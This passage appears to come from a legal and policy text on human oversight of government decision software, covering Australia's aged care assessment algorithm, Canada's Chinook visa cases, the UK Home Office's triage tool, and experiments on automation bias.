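Schwarzmann (2024) reports in *The Computer Says So* that the UK Home Office has used algorithms to detect sham marriages, sort visa applications and process data from migrants' GPS tags. Another Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, recommends which case or action enforcement staff should consider next. The charity Privacy International obtained the tool's training manuals under freedom of information law, and the *Guardian* described them in November 2024. Officials could accept a recommendation by clicking a button and confirming that the case was up to date on other Home Office systems, but to reject one they had to tick boxes and write an explanation.

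The Home Office called the tool a rules-based aid to workflow and said that a caseworker reviewed every recommendation individually. Managers also have good reason to ask why staff reject recommendations, because the explanations can expose a bad rule and make it harder for an official to show favouritism.

But they also make rejecting a recommendation slower than accepting it. Suppose an official handles 60 cases a day and disagrees with 15 recommendations. If accepting takes ten seconds and rejecting takes four minutes, she spends nearly an hour longer on those 15 cases than a colleague who accepts everything. The colleague will look more productive, and his records won't show whether he opened the files.

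How fully an official must explain a decision should depend on its effect on the person. The official would give reasons for any decision that harms someone's interests, whether or not the tool recommended it, and write only a short note for a favourable one. If officials had to explain every recommendation they accepted or rejected, those who accept most of them would soon be pasting in the same sentence. Managers who want to know more about rejected recommendations can ask about a sample afterwards.

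How much the imbalance matters depends on what the tool recommends. Choosing which file to open next is more like choosing which fruit shop to inspect than ordering someone's removal from the country. A single click may be enough to decide the order of work, but it would be very hard to defend for an enforcement action. The people affected are also poorly placed to complain about the design. Schwarzmann, a lawyer who represents migrants, had never had a client whom the Home Office had told about its use of such tools.

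### How the Integrated Assessment Tool works

Support at Home is the Australian program that pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and transport for older people living in their own homes. It began on 1 November 2025 with eight levels of ongoing funding. The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) determines which level a person receives. Senate evidence in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* and other accounts describe the process as follows:

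1. A trained assessor visits or telephones the older person. About 24 per cent of assessments take place by phone, and one for a client with complex needs can last up to three hours.
2. The assessor answers the tool's questions about the person's health, mobility and circumstances. The tool combines 11 established assessment instruments, and the assessor can add notes in free-text fields.
3. The assessor runs the algorithm, which converts the structured answers into a funding level. It does not read the notes. A separate algorithm sets the priority category, which affects how long the person waits.
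4. An assessment delegate checks that the assessor has completed the tool properly.
5. The assessor uses the notes to write a support plan within the funding level.

The algorithm does not have to be sophisticated to have this effect. The Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm as rules-based.

Earlier versions of the tool let assessors override the result. The department began building prototypes in 2020, and in 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which actors played the older people and assessors could override the result. A larger trial with real assessments ran between April and July 2023. In the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove the override, and the change took effect with the new program in November 2025. Liao notes in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that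 the department had promised assessors an override in early guidance.

At the Senate hearing, independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if she could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, replied that the delegate was "a point of check and balance". Atkinson said the assessor decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers accurately represent the person, but does not decide the outcome. This division of work is coherent, but it gives the person who has spent three hours with the client no say over the funding.

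### What the Aged Care Act leaves to the official

The rule against fettering protects only a discretion that a statute grants. If Parliament prescribes one result, an official who applies it does not break the rule, because she has not refused to consider anything she was free to consider.

The Aged Care Act 2024, as passed (Australian Government, 2024), makes the System Governor, who is the secretary of the health department, responsible for deciding a person's classification level. Under section 78(1), the System Governor "must establish" the level in accordance with any criteria, methods or procedures in the rules. Section 81(3) allows the rules to specify methods that the System Governor must follow. Neither provision gives the System Governor a choice between levels.

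The minister, Sam Rae, made the Australian Government's *Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025) in September 2025. Section 81-10 covers the levels and criteria for ongoing home support. Under the Act, the roles that remain for people are these:

| Step | Provision | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the older person | Section 76 | Use professional judgement in answering the tool's questions |
| Set the funding level | Section 78(1) | Apply the rules, with no general power to choose another level |
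| Set the priority | Sections 85 and 86 | Recommend a category against set criteria; the decision must be consistent with the assessor's report |
| Replace a program's decision | Section 582(4) | Substitute another decision if satisfied that the program's is "not correct" |
| Correct an earlier level | Section 83 | Change it if satisfied that the assessment or decision was incorrect |
| Reconsider on request | Section 564 | Affirm the decision, vary it or substitute a new one |

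The Act gives automation a much more complete legal basis than the older welfare law does. Section 582 names the decisions that a program may make and treats them as the System Governor's. Only a senior executive in the department can be delegated the power to arrange for a program to make them, and the department must publish the provisions that the arrangement covers. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Statement on automated administration actions* (2025) lists these provisions and confirms that the IAT algorithm sets levels for ongoing home support. The System Governor must also take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program's decisions are valid, although a failure to do so does not itself invalidate them.

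Section 582(4) lets the System Governor replace a level that is "not correct", so its usefulness as an override depends on what those words mean. If an assessor enters that a man can shower alone when he cannot, the resulting level is incorrect and the System Governor can replace it. But suppose every answer is accurate and the level still pays for far less help than the man needs. If a correct level is whatever the prescribed method produces from accurate answers, the System Governor cannot use section 582(4) to help him.

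The department seems to read the law this way, since Atkinson told the Senate that the delegate "is not permitted to override the classification". An advocate could try a wider argument from section 83, which covers decisions that are incorrect "for any other reason" and requires the System Governor to consider any relevant material, including new information. But section 78(1) makes the prescribed method the measure of a correct decision. The applicant might do better to argue that the code does not match section 81-10. The disputes over ASIC's business names show that a tribunal will sometimes rely on the words a program is meant to apply rather than on the program itself.

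Parliament also weakened the protection against dictation, because section 579 requires delegates to comply with directions from the person who gave them the power.

The assessor still uses judgement when answering the questions. If she thinks a level is too low, she can go back over her answers, and a delegate who finds errors can return the assessment to her. But with the override removed, she will also be tempted to adjust a borderline answer until the level looks right. No published figures show how often this happens. An open override would at least leave a record that she disagreed with the result.

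### The government's case for a fixed result

Greg Pugh, the department's first assistant secretary for home support, told the Senate that the old system gave assessors so much discretion that people with similar clinical needs received "vastly different outcomes", which could depend on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, roughly 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages were approved at level four, then the highest, but in some jurisdictions the figure was as high as 60 per cent. Pugh added that some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to $4 billion in unspent package funds.

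The level four figures are the strongest part of this argument. Some places have frailer populations, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Aged care funding is also limited, as the department has pointed out, so if assessors can raise the level of anyone they feel sorry for, people they have never met may wait longer for help. A fixed result protects those who have no assessor arguing for them.

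Rae also defends the system as faster. The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026) reports his claim that the median wait for an assessment had fallen below a month, from as long as ten months under the old system. His claim compares a typical wait now with a very long one before. The audit office gives an average wait of 53.5 days for October 2025, excluding hospital assessments, so waits have probably fallen, but by less than his comparison suggests. The government also merged three assessment arrangements into one, which could have shortened waits even if assessors had kept their override.

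When the Senate debated restoring the override, Rae said it would cost $6 billion to $11 billion and add around five months to waiting times. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) calls these claims unsubstantiated. Overrides that mostly raise funding would cost money, but the amount depends on how often assessors would use them.

Pugh's evidence on inconsistency also comes from a system in which assessors had no common starting point, so it shows why unguided discretion was a problem but is weak evidence against an override with written reasons. Assessors who started from the algorithm's level and had to justify any change would probably disagree less than they did before. The department could compare assessors and question those who departed from the algorithm unusually often.

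### What the critics say goes wrong

An expert commentary in Aged Care Insite argues that each of the 11 instruments in the tool has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. This may overstate the problem, because errors in different directions can cancel out. The commentary's stronger objection is that no studies show how well the combined assessments predict the services people later need, so outsiders cannot tell how good the algorithm is.

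Critics also point to conditions that the tool handles badly. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently they needed help. Palliative Care Australia objects that the tool does not specifically assess palliative care needs. In both cases, an experienced assessor may know that someone who can manage today will not manage in two months, but she can only record this in notes that the algorithm does not use.

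The number of review requests has risen sharply. Liao counts 989 since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. By early June the department had finalised 606 of them, with these outcomes:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Varied or set aside | 132 |
| Affirmed | 92 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained in the published breakdown | 65 |

Reviewers therefore changed 132 (about 59 per cent) of the 224 decisions that they are known to have either affirmed or changed. These figures do not measure how often the tool is wrong, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a wrong result. The requests are also few compared with the roughly 250,000 assessments completed in the first half of 2026, but frail people may not know that they can ask, and publicity may have encouraged others to do so.

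The reviews weaken the claim that checking how the assessor completed the tool is enough, because all 132 people had already been through that check. Patricia Sparrow, who heads the advocacy group COTA Australia, argues that older people should not have to prove an assessment wrong.

### The Senate's bill and the Ombudsman's report

In mid-2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor Party opposed. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result that understated a person's needs or priority, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and allow anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 to seek a backdated reassessment.

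An override that can only raise a result protects the individual, but it strengthens the government's concern about cost, because assessors would correct results that were too low but not those that were too high. The sponsors could have addressed this by letting assessors change a result in either direction, though some older people would then have lost funding.

The House of Representatives rejected the bill. The following month the Senate agreed to a Greens motion calling on the government to abolish the tool, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate backs call to scrap aged care assessment tool*. The motion did not bind the government.

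On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman published an investigation that found the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). An ombudsman can make such a finding even if every decision was lawful, so it is consistent with the view that the Act left delegates no discretion to fetter. The Ombudsman accepted that current law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, and recommended changing the law so that a delegate could substitute a decision if the outcome was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests.

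The proposed test would help the man whose answers are all accurate but whose funding is too low, because it would cover whether the decision suits the person as well as whether it is correct. The existing test covers only correctness. The change would create a real discretion, so the rule against fettering would apply to it.

The Ombudsman also criticised the tool as a "technological black box". The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce results. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Assessors in the 2022 trial could still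 override the result, so that trial could not show what would happen once they lost that power.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. Its case for an override holds without that evidence, because any tool that makes half a million assessments a year will misjudge some people, and somebody should be able to help them. But the error rate would affect which kind of override is best. Referring cases to a small group of senior officials could be enough if mistakes are rare, but frequent mistakes would overwhelm them.

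The government accepted six of the ten recommendations but only noted the one on override. In November a Senate committee's interim report called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that the committee found flawed scoring was delaying care and pushing people into hospital or residential care too early. Yesil observes that an override would leave the faults in the software. The agency would still have to find out why assessors kept changing the same kind of result and fix the scoring. Otherwise, each new client would depend on an assessor noticing the problem.

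### The route due in January 2027

The government has chosen referral. From 11 January 2027, an assessor can advise that the tool is unsuitable for someone with complex conditions. If a departmental delegate accepts the advice, the department will use what Rae calls "an alternate clinically informed approach". He regards this as "importantly different" from an override.

The assessor has to say that the tool cannot properly assess the person, not just that she disagrees with the level. That may well be true of someone with a rare degenerative disease. It is probably not true of a widow with ordinary arthritis, even if her result seems two levels too low, because the tool was designed for people like her. The widow can still seek a review, but she has to start it herself.

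Referral keeps most results consistent, should cost much less than a general override, and gives the government a manageable way to learn where the tool fails. But even if assessors referred only one case in a hundred, the department would receive about 5,000 a year and would need enough clinicians to decide them quickly. The Older Persons Advocacy Network welcomed the plan but asked how people could appeal and how the process would handle changing needs.

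The route would be more useful if the assessor could start a referral from the results screen with a short explanation, and if the older person could ask her to do so. The department should count referrals separately from her ordinary workload. Otherwise the software could discourage her from using a route the law allows. An independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms is due to report in the first half of 2027, so it will probably have no more than a few months of cases on which to judge the new route.

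### Computer-generated plans in the disability scheme

The National Disability Insurance Scheme could face the same problem under different law. *Guardian Australia* reported in December 2025 that the agency running the scheme planned to have a program generate participants' support plans, which staff would have no discretion to amend. As in aged care, a person would conduct the assessment and a program would calculate the funding from the answers.

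The aged care law mostly removed the choice of level before the program was involved. The disability scheme's Act still contains discretions, even though programs may now exercise them. If the assessment has no question about a mother nearly exhausted from caring for her son, and staff cannot amend the plan, the agency could be fettering its discretion, a problem the aged care department largely avoids. The agency head's power to intervene would help only if someone told the head about the family's case.

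## What the official must do before deciding

An official who can reject her software's recommendation must still decide whether to do so. Administrative law has no special procedure for this. She must consider the case as carefully as if a junior colleague had made the recommendation, although she can't question the software as she could a colleague. Canadian judges have heard a series of challenges to visa refusals that officers prepared with processing software. Applicants generally lost when they objected to the software and did better when they showed that the officer's reasons ignored their evidence.

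### Five steps and the errors they prevent

Suppose a tool recommends that the licensing delegate refuse the would-be driving instructor's application because of an old theft conviction. The delegate should take five steps before deciding.

| Step | In the licensing office | Legal error if she skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the question the statute asks | Is the applicant a fit and proper person now and, if so, should she have a licence? | Answering the wrong question |
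| Look at the relevant material as well as the summary | Open the references and the record of the conviction | Ignoring a relevant consideration |
| Consider what the person has said | Read the applicant's letter about the past eight years | Denying her a fair hearing |
| Find out what the tool leaves out | Learn that it reads the form but not the attachments | Deciding without reasonable inquiry |
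| Form a view that could differ from the tool's | Decide how much the theft still matters | Acting under dictation or fettering the discretion |

The first step is easy to miss because the tool may measure something slightly different from what the Act requires the delegate to decide. For example, a score might estimate how often instructors with similar records attract complaints. The delegate may find that useful, but she still has to decide whether this applicant is fit and proper.

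The official does not have to read every page herself. In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986), the High Court of Australia accepted that a minister may rely on a summary prepared by his department. But the summary in that case left out an important fact, and the court held that the minister had therefore failed to consider it. A delegate who relies on a program's summary runs the same risk. She can reduce it by checking the list of documents on the file and opening the ones that matter most.

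Considering what the person has said may also mean asking them for more information. If the tool has matched the applicant to a second conviction in another database and the delegate intends to rely on the match, fairness will normally require her to tell the applicant first, because the match may be to somebody else with the same name.

The official can complete the last step without disagreeing with the tool. An official who accepts 95 of 100 recommendations may have considered all of them properly. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in a September 2026 report that a reviewer needs enough information and independence to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output (cited in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*).

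### The duty to inquire and its limits

The duty to make reasonable inquiries comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council* (1977). A council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate, and the Secretary of State doubted that the council could select the pupils in time. He considered its decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

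The House of Lords ruled against the minister. As Huq sets out, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

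The duty has limits, as *R (Plantagenet Alliance Ltd) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2014) shows. The Alliance, a group of people who claimed a family connection to Richard III, argued unsuccessfully that the government should have consulted more widely about where to rebury him. The court said that it is mainly for the public authority to decide what inquiries to make and how far to take them. A judge will intervene only if the missing information was so important that deciding without it was irrational, not just because another inquiry would have been sensible. In *Balajigari*, a 2019 immigration case, the Court of Appeal added that the wider the discretion, the more important it is for the authority to have the relevant information.

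So the licensing delegate does not act unlawfully merely because she could have learned more about the tool. But relying on a character score would be hard to defend if nobody had found out what it measures.

Huq argues that if AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry must cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The extent of this inquiry would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. An official would need to inquire very little into a tool that sorts letters by date, but much more into one that rates applicants' characters, because the quality of that tool's training data, design and testing could determine whether its ratings mean anything.

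Paul Craig, whose textbook *Administrative Law* Huq discusses, doubts that the usual test of irrationality is strict enough. He thinks the duty should be more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. As an alternative, he suggests that courts look more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing test can do this, because if an authority relies heavily on a recommendation, information about the tool's reliability becomes central to the decision, and deciding without that information may be irrational.

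Huq's approach is easier for a court to adopt because it needs no new legal test. Its weakness is that *Plantagenet Alliance* leaves the choice of inquiries largely to the authority, and an applicant who has never seen the tool's test results will struggle to prove that they were central. Craig's approach would give the applicant a better chance, but judges would have to assess technical testing they may not understand well. Neither approach gives the applicant access to the test results.

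Butler (2025), who calls assisted decisions "augmented" decision-making, concludes in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* that the legal doctrine on delegating decisions within government has serious difficulty accommodating algorithms. The duty to inquire avoids some of that difficulty because a court can ask what the official knew when she relied on the program without first deciding whether a program can hold any part of her power.

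### What a busy official can know about a tool

A delegate with thirty files to decide today cannot audit a machine learning model. She has no access to the training data and probably would not know how to assess it. If each delegate had to investigate the tool separately, the office would also repeat the same work hundreds of times and get different answers.

The agency should therefore make some inquiries once, on behalf of all its officials, and repeat them when the tool or the law changes. It should find out whether the tool's output is relevant to the statutory question, what data the tool uses, how accurate it was on cases like the agency's own, and whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns in *AI in local decision making* that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where the key inputs came from or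 how good they were. When a contractor supplies the tool, the Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to seek assurance from the contractor that the system meets legal requirements, and says that using an outside provider does not relieve agencies of their own responsibilities.

The agency then has to tell its officials what it found. A single page could cover what the tool measures, which documents it reads and which kinds of case it handles badly. At Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, some tools can approve an application automatically but cannot refuse one. According to *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, an IRCC briefing note for question time in Parliament, the department trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. Without that training, an officer could easily take a missing approval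 as a warning about the applicant.

An agency can also reduce the inquiries its officials must make by not buying certain tools. Schwarzmann reports that the Canadian department banned tools that automate refusals and tools whose results nobody can explain. The second ban helps individual officers, who could do little with a recommendation that even the tool's designers could not explain.

The official must still notice when the general information matters to the case in front of her. If, according to the page, the tool does not read attachments, and this applicant has attached three references, she has to read them. If the agency has told her nothing about the tool, she can still decide lawfully by working from the file and giving its recommendation no weight.

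Good software makes this easier. The Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests that a system set out the factors an official should consider, link to guidance, require her to record her reasons, and permit human judgement only where it is relevant. Agencies should be careful with the last suggestion, because it works only if the designers have read the Act correctly. The system that cancelled job seekers' payments gave officials no room for judgement where the law required it.

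### The Chinook cases

IRCC introduced software called Chinook in 2018 to handle a growing number of temporary visa applications. The Federal Court described how it works in *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). Chinook is based on Excel and displays information from the department's main case system, such as age and marital status, in columns. Officers can look at the application itself at the same time. Another part of the program offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt to the applicant.

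IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) states that the tool uses no artificial intelligence, contains no decision-making algorithm and does not lead to less thorough reviews. The first two points seem right, but they do not prove the third. A spreadsheet can affect a decision by determining what an officer sees first and which reasons are quickest to insert.

Six cases show how applicants have fared:

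| Case | What the applicant argued | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Haghshenas* (2023) | Software had made the decision | Lost, because the evidence showed that an officer had made it |
| *Raja* (2023) | Chinook was too fast for a proper assessment | Lost, because nothing showed that the officer had missed a key point |
| *Safarian* (2023) | The stock reasons made no sense on the facts | Won, because the reasons were illogical |
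| *Khosravi* (2023) | The officer had ignored a detailed study plan | Won, because the reasons did not respond to the plan |
| *Mehrara* (2024) | Chinook had fettered the officer, and the reasons contradicted the evidence | Lost the first argument and won the second |
| *Juarez Lopez* (2025) | The officer's use of Chinook was improper, and the reasons ignored her evidence | Lost, because the reasons were adequate and the evidence about Chinook was too weak |

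Mr Haghshenas, who had applied for a work permit, questioned Chinook's reliability and objected to machine learning replacing human input. Prehar reports in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* that the department did not rebut these claims and that nobody explained to the court how Chinook worked. Justice Brown nevertheless dismissed the case. He said that an officer had made the decision, and that its reasonableness did not depend on whether anyone had used AI. He added that holding otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

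A sound decision does not become unsound because a computer helped. But the rules against dictation and fettering govern how an official reaches a decision, so the process is part of what makes it lawful. A finding that an officer made the decision does not show how much she relied on the software.

In *Raja*, the applicant complained that Chinook produced notes on many applications in "a fraction of the time". Justice Ahmed did not rule out that an applicant could show the tool had caused a specific unfairness, but Mr Raja had no evidence of one. Karas and Asadi (2026) conclude in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* that in practice a challenger must connect the tool to a concrete error, such as a failure to consider important evidence. Suspicious similarities between decisions are not enough. In a case described in Mondaq's *How to challenge a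 legal decision made with AI*, members of one family received largely the same decisions. The court said that the family members had relied on the same documents, and that different reasons would have been more of a problem.

The applicants in *Safarian* and *Khosravi* did better because they concentrated on the reasons. Justice Grammond, who decided both cases, accepted standard wording if he was satisfied that the officer had thought about the facts. Ms Khosravi had explained her study plan and change of career in some detail, and a stock sentence did not show that the officer had understood them. The judge did not know whether Chinook had caused the problem, but he warned that a decision may well be unreasonable if such a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision" of the application.

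*Mehrara* examined the software most closely. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, wanted to study management in Canada. Her production business had halted during the pandemic, and she explained in detail how the course would help her start another. The officer saw no "logical progression" in this plan and doubted that she would go home afterwards.

Her lawyers argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion. They cited the officer's failure to produce the user manuals, the similarity between her sworn statement and another officer's, and their own estimate of how little time she had for each file. The Federal Court called the argument speculative. The time estimate rested on untested assumptions that the department disputed, and the statements might have been similar because lawyers drafted both. Justice Battista also refused to drop the usual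 presumption that an official has considered all the evidence. Without it, officials would have to list and discuss every document.

The applicant won anyway, because the officer had not explained why she preferred her own conclusion to detailed evidence against it. The judge therefore thought it unnecessary to examine how the software worked. An applicant can compare her evidence with the official's reasons and point to what is missing.

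The court was less comfortable with Chinook's "risk indicators". A separate tool looks for patterns linked to past fraud and other problems, and approved indicators can then appear in Chinook. None appeared on Ms Mehrara's file. The officer testified that she did not know what the indicators were, and the judge took this as further evidence that they had played no part in the decision. That was reasonable in this case, but it would be worrying if an officer who knew as little received a file with an indicator on it, because she could not judge how much weight to give it.

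Every day the department deleted the material that Chinook generated, so Ms Mehrara could not have obtained the officer's working notes or the spreadsheet. Justice Battista did not need them, but warned that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly where risk indicators are present. It is hard for applicants to prove what the software did if the records no longer exist. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that judicial review is a poor way to find out how a government uses technology, and recommends access-to-information requests and changes to the law instead.

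In the Federal Court's *Juarez Lopez v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), the officer's reasons carried the same time stamp as the note that Chinook had assisted. Justice Grammond observed that a time stamp does not show how long the officer spent on the application beforehand, so the match does not prove that the officer decided without thinking. Ms Juárez had two degrees and wanted to take a diploma in personal fitness training. Her explanation was "extremely vague", unlike Ms Khosravi's, and the officer's short reasons answered it adequately.

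These six cases may not be typical. Prehar, an immigration lawyer, says many early challenges to Chinook settled before a hearing, and believes the department argued *Haghshenas* as a test case, which went heavily in its favour.

The reasons matter beyond Chinook. In the Federal Court's *Akbar Pour Shandiz v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2026), an officer had refused a restaurant manager's application to study for an MBA without mentioning her six-page study plan. At the hearing, the government's lawyer suggested that the plan was too vague. Justice Thorne agreed that this could have been a valid reason if the officer had given it, but would not guess that the officer had thought so. An official therefore has to weigh the important evidence before deciding, because a lawyer cannot do it afterwards.

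Comparing reasons with evidence worked well against Chinook because its stock sentences often fitted the facts badly. A language model can describe the weaknesses of an applicant's study plan and explain why they matter, so the reasons could look responsive even if no official had read the plan.

### A drafted refusal and ten minutes

So far, software has also made mistakes that an attentive official should catch. In February 2026 IRCC refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist working at McMaster University. Powell (2026) describes her as a post-doctoral researcher with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. The department described her work as "wiring and assembling control circuits" and building robot panels, according to the Toronto Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. A disclaimer said that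 generative AI had supported the processing, but that an officer had verified all generated content and that AI had not made or recommended the decision. Her lawyer believes that the software hallucinated the job description. Whatever its source, anyone who had compared the description with her application should have noticed that it was wrong.

Suppose that the licensing office uses a language model to read files and draft decisions. It drafts a refusal for the applicant with the theft conviction, and the delegate has ten minutes to consider it. According to the draft, the conviction is only eight years old, office policy bars anyone convicted of dishonesty in the past ten years, and she has provided no evidence of good character since. The draft cites a tribunal decision in support. The file contains her letter and a reference from a supermarket manager who has trusted her with the day's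 takings for five years, but the model missed the reference because somebody had scanned it sideways.

In the unlawful version, she opens the draft first and finds it persuasive. She checks that the applicant's name, the date of the conviction and the section of the Act are correct. She fixes a spelling mistake, ticks a box to confirm that she has verified the content, and signs after four minutes. But she has applied the policy as if it were a rule, ignored the best evidence in the applicant's favour and adopted a conclusion that she never tested. Fixing the spelling and ticking the box do not cure these errors, just as a green light did not show that a Revenue NSW delegate had considered a debtor's case.

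In the lawful version, she might use the time like this:

- **Minute 1:** She reads the section and notes the two questions she has to answer: whether the applicant is fit and proper, and whether to license her.
- **Minutes 2 to 5:** She looks through the file, turns the sideways page around, and reads the reference and the applicant's letter.
- **Minute 6:** She writes a sentence giving her provisional view.
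- **Minutes 7 to 9:** She opens the draft and compares each statement with the file. She deletes the claim that there is no evidence of good character and corrects the description of the policy, which allows exceptions. She cannot find the tribunal decision, so she deletes that too.
- **Minute 10:** She decides, or sets the file aside because she needs longer.

The law does not require the official to read the file before the draft, but doing so makes the draft less likely to shape her view, a danger that experiments on automation bias have examined. Checking the citation matters whether a person or a program supplied it. Mach (2026) reports in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* that Canada's Federal Court found in November 2026 that a citation to a nonexistent source had undermined an adjudicator's decision to remove a man's refugee status.

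After reading the reference, the delegate may well grant the licence, but she could also lawfully refuse it. She might conclude, for example, that the applicant's blaming the shop for the theft in the letter outweighs five years of honest work. If she refuses, she can keep any sentences in the draft that she has checked and agrees with, but she has to add her reasons for giving the reference less weight.

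If the file contained a forty-page court transcript that mattered to the decision, ten minutes would not be enough, and the delegate should take longer even if she misses her target. *Plantagenet Alliance* gives officials some freedom to decide which further inquiries to make, but it does not excuse them from considering important evidence they already have. If most files need twenty minutes, the office has to change the target or find more delegates.

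## Testing whether the official really decides

A delegate who reads the whole file and a delegate who only corrects the draft's spelling can sign identical refusals, so a manager cannot tell the two delegates apart from the decisions alone. The easiest number to collect is the override rate, the share of cases in which officials depart from the tool's recommendation, but it means little unless the manager also knows how often the tool is wrong. She can estimate that by having someone decide a random sample of cases again, and she can test her staff by giving them some recommendations she knows are wrong.

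### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, calls omission and commission errors. A delegate makes an omission error if she overlooks a suspended driver licence because the system raised no alert. She makes a commission error if she refuses an applicant over a conviction that, according to the file, belongs to somebody else. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research in aviation, medicine and the military that found people are most likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot else to think about.

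Officials also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The same workforce can both accept bad advice and reject good advice. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more did better on questions it answered correctly and worse on those it got wrong. Telling staff to be more sceptical may therefore just replace one mistake with the other.

To measure both tendencies, the agency has to know whether the tool was right:

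| | Official accepts the result | Official replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool was right** | Good advice used | Good advice rejected |
| **Tool was wrong** | Error stands | Error corrected, if her own result is right |

The share of the computer's wrong results that officials accept measures over-reliance, and the share of its right results that they replace measures under-reliance. The override rate counts every replacement, so it mixes good corrections with bad ones.

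The right answer is easy to define for a question about three years of licence history, but much harder to define for a discretionary decision. The agency could count a recommendation as wrong only if it relies on a false fact, misstates the law, ignores important evidence or proposes something that no experienced delegate would defend.

### Experiments on officials and caseworkers

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands. They showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert.

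The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, whether from an algorithm or an expert, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence. An office with this problem could still have a respectable override rate, because its officials would be correcting the tool in other people's cases.

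The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suspect the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, an effect that may not last.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result from a trial that simulated a chatbot. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for food benefits under the US program SNAP, but do not decide applications. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. Thirty-one worked without help, while 94 saw a suggested answer to every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so that the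 simulated chatbot was between 53 and 100 per cent accurate.

Suggestions helped on average, and caseworkers who saw almost perfect ones scored 76 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for those without help. But wrong suggestions did a lot of damage. The table gives the share of correct answers on the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion:

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
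|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 questions | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Only four of these questions were easy, so the first row is less certain than the others. Still, many caseworkers evidently abandoned an answer they would have got right on their own. They also ignored good advice, missing about a third of the hard questions even when every suggestion was correct. Their impressions of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy.

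The Dutch and American results may be compatible, because the Dutch participants had conflicting evidence in front of them, while the American caseworkers had only their memory of the rules. A delegate with the file open is probably somewhere in between. The American trial did not test whether caseworkers would have followed a wrong suggestion from a colleague just as readily, so it shows that bad advice does harm but not that people defer to computers in particular.

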